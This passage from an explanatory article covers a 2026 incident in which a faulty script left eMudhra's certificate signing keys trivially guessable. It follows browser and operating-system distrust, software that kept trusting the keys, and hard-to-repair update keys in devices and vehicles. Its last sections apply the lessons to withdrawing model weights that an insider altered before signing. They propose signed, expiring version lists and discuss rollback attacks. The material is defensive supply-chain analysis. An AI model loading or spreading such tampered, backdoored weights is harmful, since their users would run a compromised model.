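2. They planned to move the keys to new sites in the United States and Europe, and wrote a Python script to rehearse the transfer. It encrypted each key, decrypted it and read it back through the computer's ordinary memory.
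3. A fault in the script kept only the first byte of each ECDSA key. The script then stored this fragment as a new key, with a label almost identical to the original's.
4. Staff picked the weak copies when they prepared the certificates.

The secret half of each key should have been a number of about 116 digits. In the eight weak keys, it ranged from 4 to 237. An attacker could calculate the public key for 1, then for 2, and so on until one matched the certificate's, which would take at most 255 attempts. Scott Helme, a security researcher, recovered all eight in less than a second, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026).

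Nobody had to steal the keys, because they were effectively public from the day eMudhra created the certificates. A trusted timestamp therefore couldn't show that any signature made with them predated the compromise. eMudhra found that it had issued no customer certificates from any of the eight, so blocking them disabled almost nothing genuine.

The weak keys went unnoticed for nearly 18 months and passed two audits, because they produced valid signatures. eMudhra's staff hadn't tested the keys' strength or compared the certified public keys with the ones they had generated. Either check would have exposed the mistake. According to iTnews, eMudhra pointed out that the industry's rules didn't require either check. But the comparison takes seconds, and any organisation that copies signing keys between devices should make it.

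There was also a warning on 5 June 2025, when Mozilla's monitoring service found six eMudhra revocation lists signed with the wrong private key (Mozilla, 2025). This would happen if staff had signed the lists with the strong original keys while the certificates contained the public halves of the weak copies. The mismatch may have had another cause, but tracing it to the ceremony could have revealed the weak keys 16 months earlier.

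### Browsers blocked the keys within hours

| Date in 2026 | Action against the eight keys |
|---|---|
| 17 October, 19:45 UTC | Google blocks them in Chrome, 100 minutes after receiving the report |
| 17 October, 22:59 UTC | Mozilla finishes blocking them in Firefox, just under three hours after its report |
| 18 October | eMudhra revokes them |
| 19 October | Apple blocks them on its devices, and Google on Android |
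| 20 October | Microsoft blocks them |

Google and Mozilla could act so quickly because their browsers regularly download short lists of certificates to reject. Users with standard settings received Mozilla's block without an update or a restart. They also had some protection before the block because the browsers require certificates to be recorded in transparency logs, and no certificates from the six website keys had appeared there. Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust* adds that an attacker could have used the keys undetected against other software, which often has no such requirement.

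### Other software kept trusting them

Safari on a Mac began rejecting the bad certificates on 19 October, but the download program curl on the same computer kept accepting them. iTnews' *Cloudflare warns fixing botched eMudhra certs goes beyond browsers* explains that curl read trust anchors from a separate file and didn't check for revocations. The programming tools git, python3, ruby, perl and openssl used that file too. Root.cz's *V macOS ještě nejsou revokované certifikáty eMudhra pro utility v příkazové řádce* found that macOS 27.2 still had the problem more than a week after the disclosure. Apple fixed it in macOS 27.2.1 and in updates to two older versions.

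Deleting eMudhra's own root from the file wasn't enough, because another authority, Sectigo, had cross-signed the eight keys (certified them as well). A program could still follow the chain to a Sectigo root. Apple's fix removed five roots, according to Root.cz's *macOS už nedůvěřuje certifikátům eMudhra ani v příkazové řádce*.

Servers had similar gaps. A container image can have its own trust list, so updating the server may leave the old list in every container. Go programs could keep accepting the keys until developers rebuilt the programs. Cloudflare warned that a successful test in a browser, or even curl, does not show how an application that checks certificates differently will behave.

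A program can end up trusting keys that were listed as distrusted. *Beware of Applications Misusing Root Stores* (Mozilla, 2021) describes scripts that copy every certificate from Mozilla's root file but ignore the entries that mark some of them as distrusted. Such a script might trust the roots of DigiNotar, a hacked certificate authority, because Mozilla had listed them in order to block them.

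Cloudflare tried to measure how much software still accepted the eMudhra keys. It added two invisible requests to some of the pages it uses to screen out bots, one to a server with a certificate from a compromised intermediate and the other to a normal server as a control. OKdiario's *La clave secreta era el número 4* (2026) reports that after 50 million probes, up-to-date browsers were mostly safe, but older browsers and bots were not. Cloudflare said Android WebView, which displays web pages inside apps, accepted the bad certificate in 30–40% of probes, although its chart showed a wider range. Cloudflare called the sample heavily skewed, so the figure doesn't measure the share of phones at risk, but it suggests that Google's block on 19 October had not reached many Android apps by the end of the month.

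Cloudflare saw no sign that anyone had intercepted traffic with the keys, but the keys had been exposed since April 2025, and Cloudflare did not begin recording connections on its main proxy servers until 21 October.

### The assurance eMudhra withdrew

On 19 October, eMudhra wrote on Mozilla's bug tracker that its eight RSA keys had taken a different path through the code and were unaffected. On 7 November it revoked all eight. In its incident report, eMudhra explained that they had gone through the same step after all. The script had not shortened them, but their private keys had been in the ordinary memory of the ceremony computer, and eMudhra couldn't show that it had followed its own rules for moving them.

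The company had no evidence that anyone had copied the RSA keys. It revoked them because it couldn't support its earlier claim that they were safe, which is the right standard for keys that can be used to authenticate any website. The company had based that claim on reading the code, and it would have been more honest to call the RSA keys "under review" until somebody had reconstructed what happened to each one.

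This revocation also affected more people. No genuine users had depended on the eight weak keys, but Mahadik reports that one of the RSA intermediates had issued 130 of the 195 customer certificates that eMudhra listed. They covered universities, colleges and a county, among others.

### Removing the roots

Mozilla also decided to remove the eMudhra root that had certified the weak keys, and Google planned to do the same in Chrome on 27 October. Blocking the intermediates had already protected both browsers, but Mozilla removed the root to protect other programs that copy its trust list without receiving its blocks. Removing it would also stop genuine certificates under the root from working. According to eMudhra (2026), there were about 30,800 of these, all belonging to one group of connected customers in the United States.

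eMudhra decided on 22 October to leave the business of selling website certificates. In the meantime, it gave the American customers replacements from an older root, called G1. On 4 November, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from G1 as well, because it was dissatisfied with eMudhra's answers about how it handled keys. Customers who had just moved to G1 therefore had to start moving again, much as OpenAI had to replace a certificate it had introduced only weeks earlier.

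The companies chose different ways to withdraw trust from G1. Chrome and Firefox were to reject certificates logged after 16 November and accept older ones until they expired. They take the date from a transparency log's signed timestamp, so eMudhra couldn't evade the deadline by backdating a certificate. Apple planned to reject every G1 certificate from 30 November, whatever its date. Microsoft planned to start removing all ten remaining eMudhra roots on 16 November.

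A cut-off date spares existing customers, but it only works in software that reads the log's promises. A plain file of roots, like the one curl used on the Mac, can't hold a date, so whoever maintains it must either keep the root and its risks or delete it and break the genuine certificates below it. On Mozilla's bug tracker, fkrenzel's report *bundeled cross-signed intermediate certificate "SSL.com TLS Transit ECC CA R2" future* described an unrelated update that switched off trust in some roots on Fedora and Red Hat systems, after which people couldn't connect to some services with curl and similar programs. Cloudflare advised customers with this kind of error not to fix it by turning off certificate checks, which would let anyone impersonate the server.

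### Devices that can't accept their own repair

A device that accepts updates signed under only one root key may have no way to get updates if that key can no longer be used, whereas a computer that loses its connection to a website can usually still download an update from somewhere else.

Microsoft's Device Update for IoT Hub sends software to connected devices. Microsoft had planned to change the service's root key on 26 August 2025 but postponed the change after customers told it about the likely impact. It promises at least a year's notice of the new date. But if an attacker exploited the current key, Microsoft would revoke it immediately and sign with the next one, so customers whose devices lack the next key would have no guaranteed time to prepare.

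The postponement was reasonable while nobody suspected a theft, but it removed the deadline that would have made customers prepare. Microsoft offers a test that partly makes up for this. The customer includes a special file in an ordinary update, which makes the service sign that update with the next key. A device that installs the update is ready for that key. Newer versions of the device software can also fetch future root keys automatically.

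The same problem is more expensive to fix in vehicles. Xu (2023), in *The issue of Root key loss and trust chain reconstruction*, asked the developers of TUF what a carmaker should do if a thief obtained its root keys and sent every vehicle a false root file. The vehicles would then reject the carmaker's files, so it would have to recall the vehicles and install the software by hand. At a hypothetical $50 a visit, recalling two million vehicles would cost $100 million.

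Xu proposed letting vehicles erase their stored root files and start again from version 1, the file installed at the factory. Justin Cappos objected that this would give the keys in version 1 permanent authority over the vehicles. Owners have often found out later that a key was weak or that they had exposed it by accident, and replacing root keys is supposed to end that danger. eMudhra's ceremony illustrates the problem. If a vehicle could always return to a root file with keys like those, anyone could take it over, no matter how many times the maker had since replaced the keys.

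Malware already on the vehicles could also ignore the instruction to reset. A maker would do better to reduce the chance of needing a recall. Cappos said organisations typically keep about five root keys in hardware, require signatures from two or three of them, and use or replace them about every six months to check that none is lost. He had not heard of an actual theft of this kind.

### Downloaded weights

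Replacing weights is easiest for a company that serves a model over the internet, because once it changes the weights on its own machines, every customer gets answers from the new version. A model hub can replace its copy just as quickly, but that helps only people who download the model afterwards.

Suppose a developer publishes version 3 of a model in March and learns in June that an insider altered the weights before they were signed. The developer deletes version 3 from the hub and publishes version 4. By then, 20,000 people have version 3 on their disks. The developer can't delete those copies. Their signature is still valid, so someone could also upload version 3 elsewhere for a rollback attack.

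Revoking the signing certificate is a poor way to withdraw version 3. It would cast doubt on every other version signed with the same key, although nobody has stolen it, and many verification programs would never check for the revocation. OpenAI was able to delay revoking its Mac certificate because its applications offered users updates in the meantime, but a folder of weights has no way to offer an update.

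One machine may also hold several copies. A user who deletes version 3 from the download folder may still have it in a container image, inside an application, or as a quantized file under another name. An administrator can search the whole disk for files with the withdrawn hash, but will miss the quantized copy because its hash is different.

### A signed list of versions

A separate signed list of versions would let the developer withdraw one file without changing the key. In the example, the list might contain the following, along with the hashes of each version's files.

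| Version | Status | Reason | What users should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superseded | A better version exists | Keep it if they wish |
| 2 | Valid, signed again | A thief may have had an earlier signing key | Check the hash and keep the file if it matches |
| 3 | Withdrawn | Someone altered the weights | Stop using it and anything made from it |
| 4 | Current | | |

The reason for revoking a file affects what people decide to do with its derivatives, the fine-tuned and quantized models that others make from it. Derivatives of the genuine version 2 are unaffected by what happened to the key, but those of version 3 may contain the insider's change. If both versions were listed only as "revoked", people would discard good derivatives or, after a few false alarms, ignore the list.

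The program that loads the model would check the list's signature, reject any list older than the last one it saw, and look up the hash of the weights before using them. It should download the whole list instead of asking about one hash, so the server doesn't learn which model each user runs. The list also needs an expiry date, as TUF metadata does, or an attacker could keep supplying the May list, in which version 3 is still current.

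Expiry dates can lock out people who are rarely online. Suppose a company runs the model on 1,000 machines, of which 900 connect every day, 80 once a month and 20 every six months. Each machine fetches a newly signed list when it connects and will not load the model after that list expires.

| Lifetime of the list | Longest a machine could go on using version 3 | Machines that stop at times although their weights are good |
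|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2 days | 100 |
| 45 days | 45 days | 20 |
| 200 days | 200 days | None |

If the list expired after two days, the machines that connect monthly would work for only about two days a month. The company can use different lifetimes for different systems. A short lifetime makes sense for an agent that reads web pages and email, because it is exposed to attackers and is online anyway. For a machine that is offline for months, a long lifetime, or a warning instead of a refusal, is more reasonable. Staff can also bring a new list on a memory stick. The list's signature protects it on the way, but someone has to remember to bring it.

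Expiry dates also make users depend on the developer to keep signing lists. eMudhra promised to keep its revocation service running until its website certificates had expired or customers had replaced them, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities*. Weights don't expire, so a developer that stops supporting a model has no natural date for ending the service. If it stops signing, programs that enforce the expiry date will refuse good weights. A final list with no expiry date would avoid that, but users would get no warning of a backdoor found later.

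A version list can protect only people whose loading program checks it. Older programs won't check it, and anyone who has the weights can turn the check off or use a different program. The developer should therefore build the check into loading software before it needs to withdraw anything. It could also borrow Microsoft's test by signing a small, harmless model with its next key to see which programs would accept a replacement.

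Derivatives remain the hardest to reach. If 200 people have fine-tuned version 3 and each result has five quantized copies, there are 1,200 more files, and none of their hashes are on the developer's list. A manifest like the one Liu and Tsai propose would help because it names the original weights, so a program could trace a derivative to version 3 and warn the user. But the people who made the derivatives would have to supply the manifests. For files without one, the developer can only publish a warning and hope that the people using those files see it.
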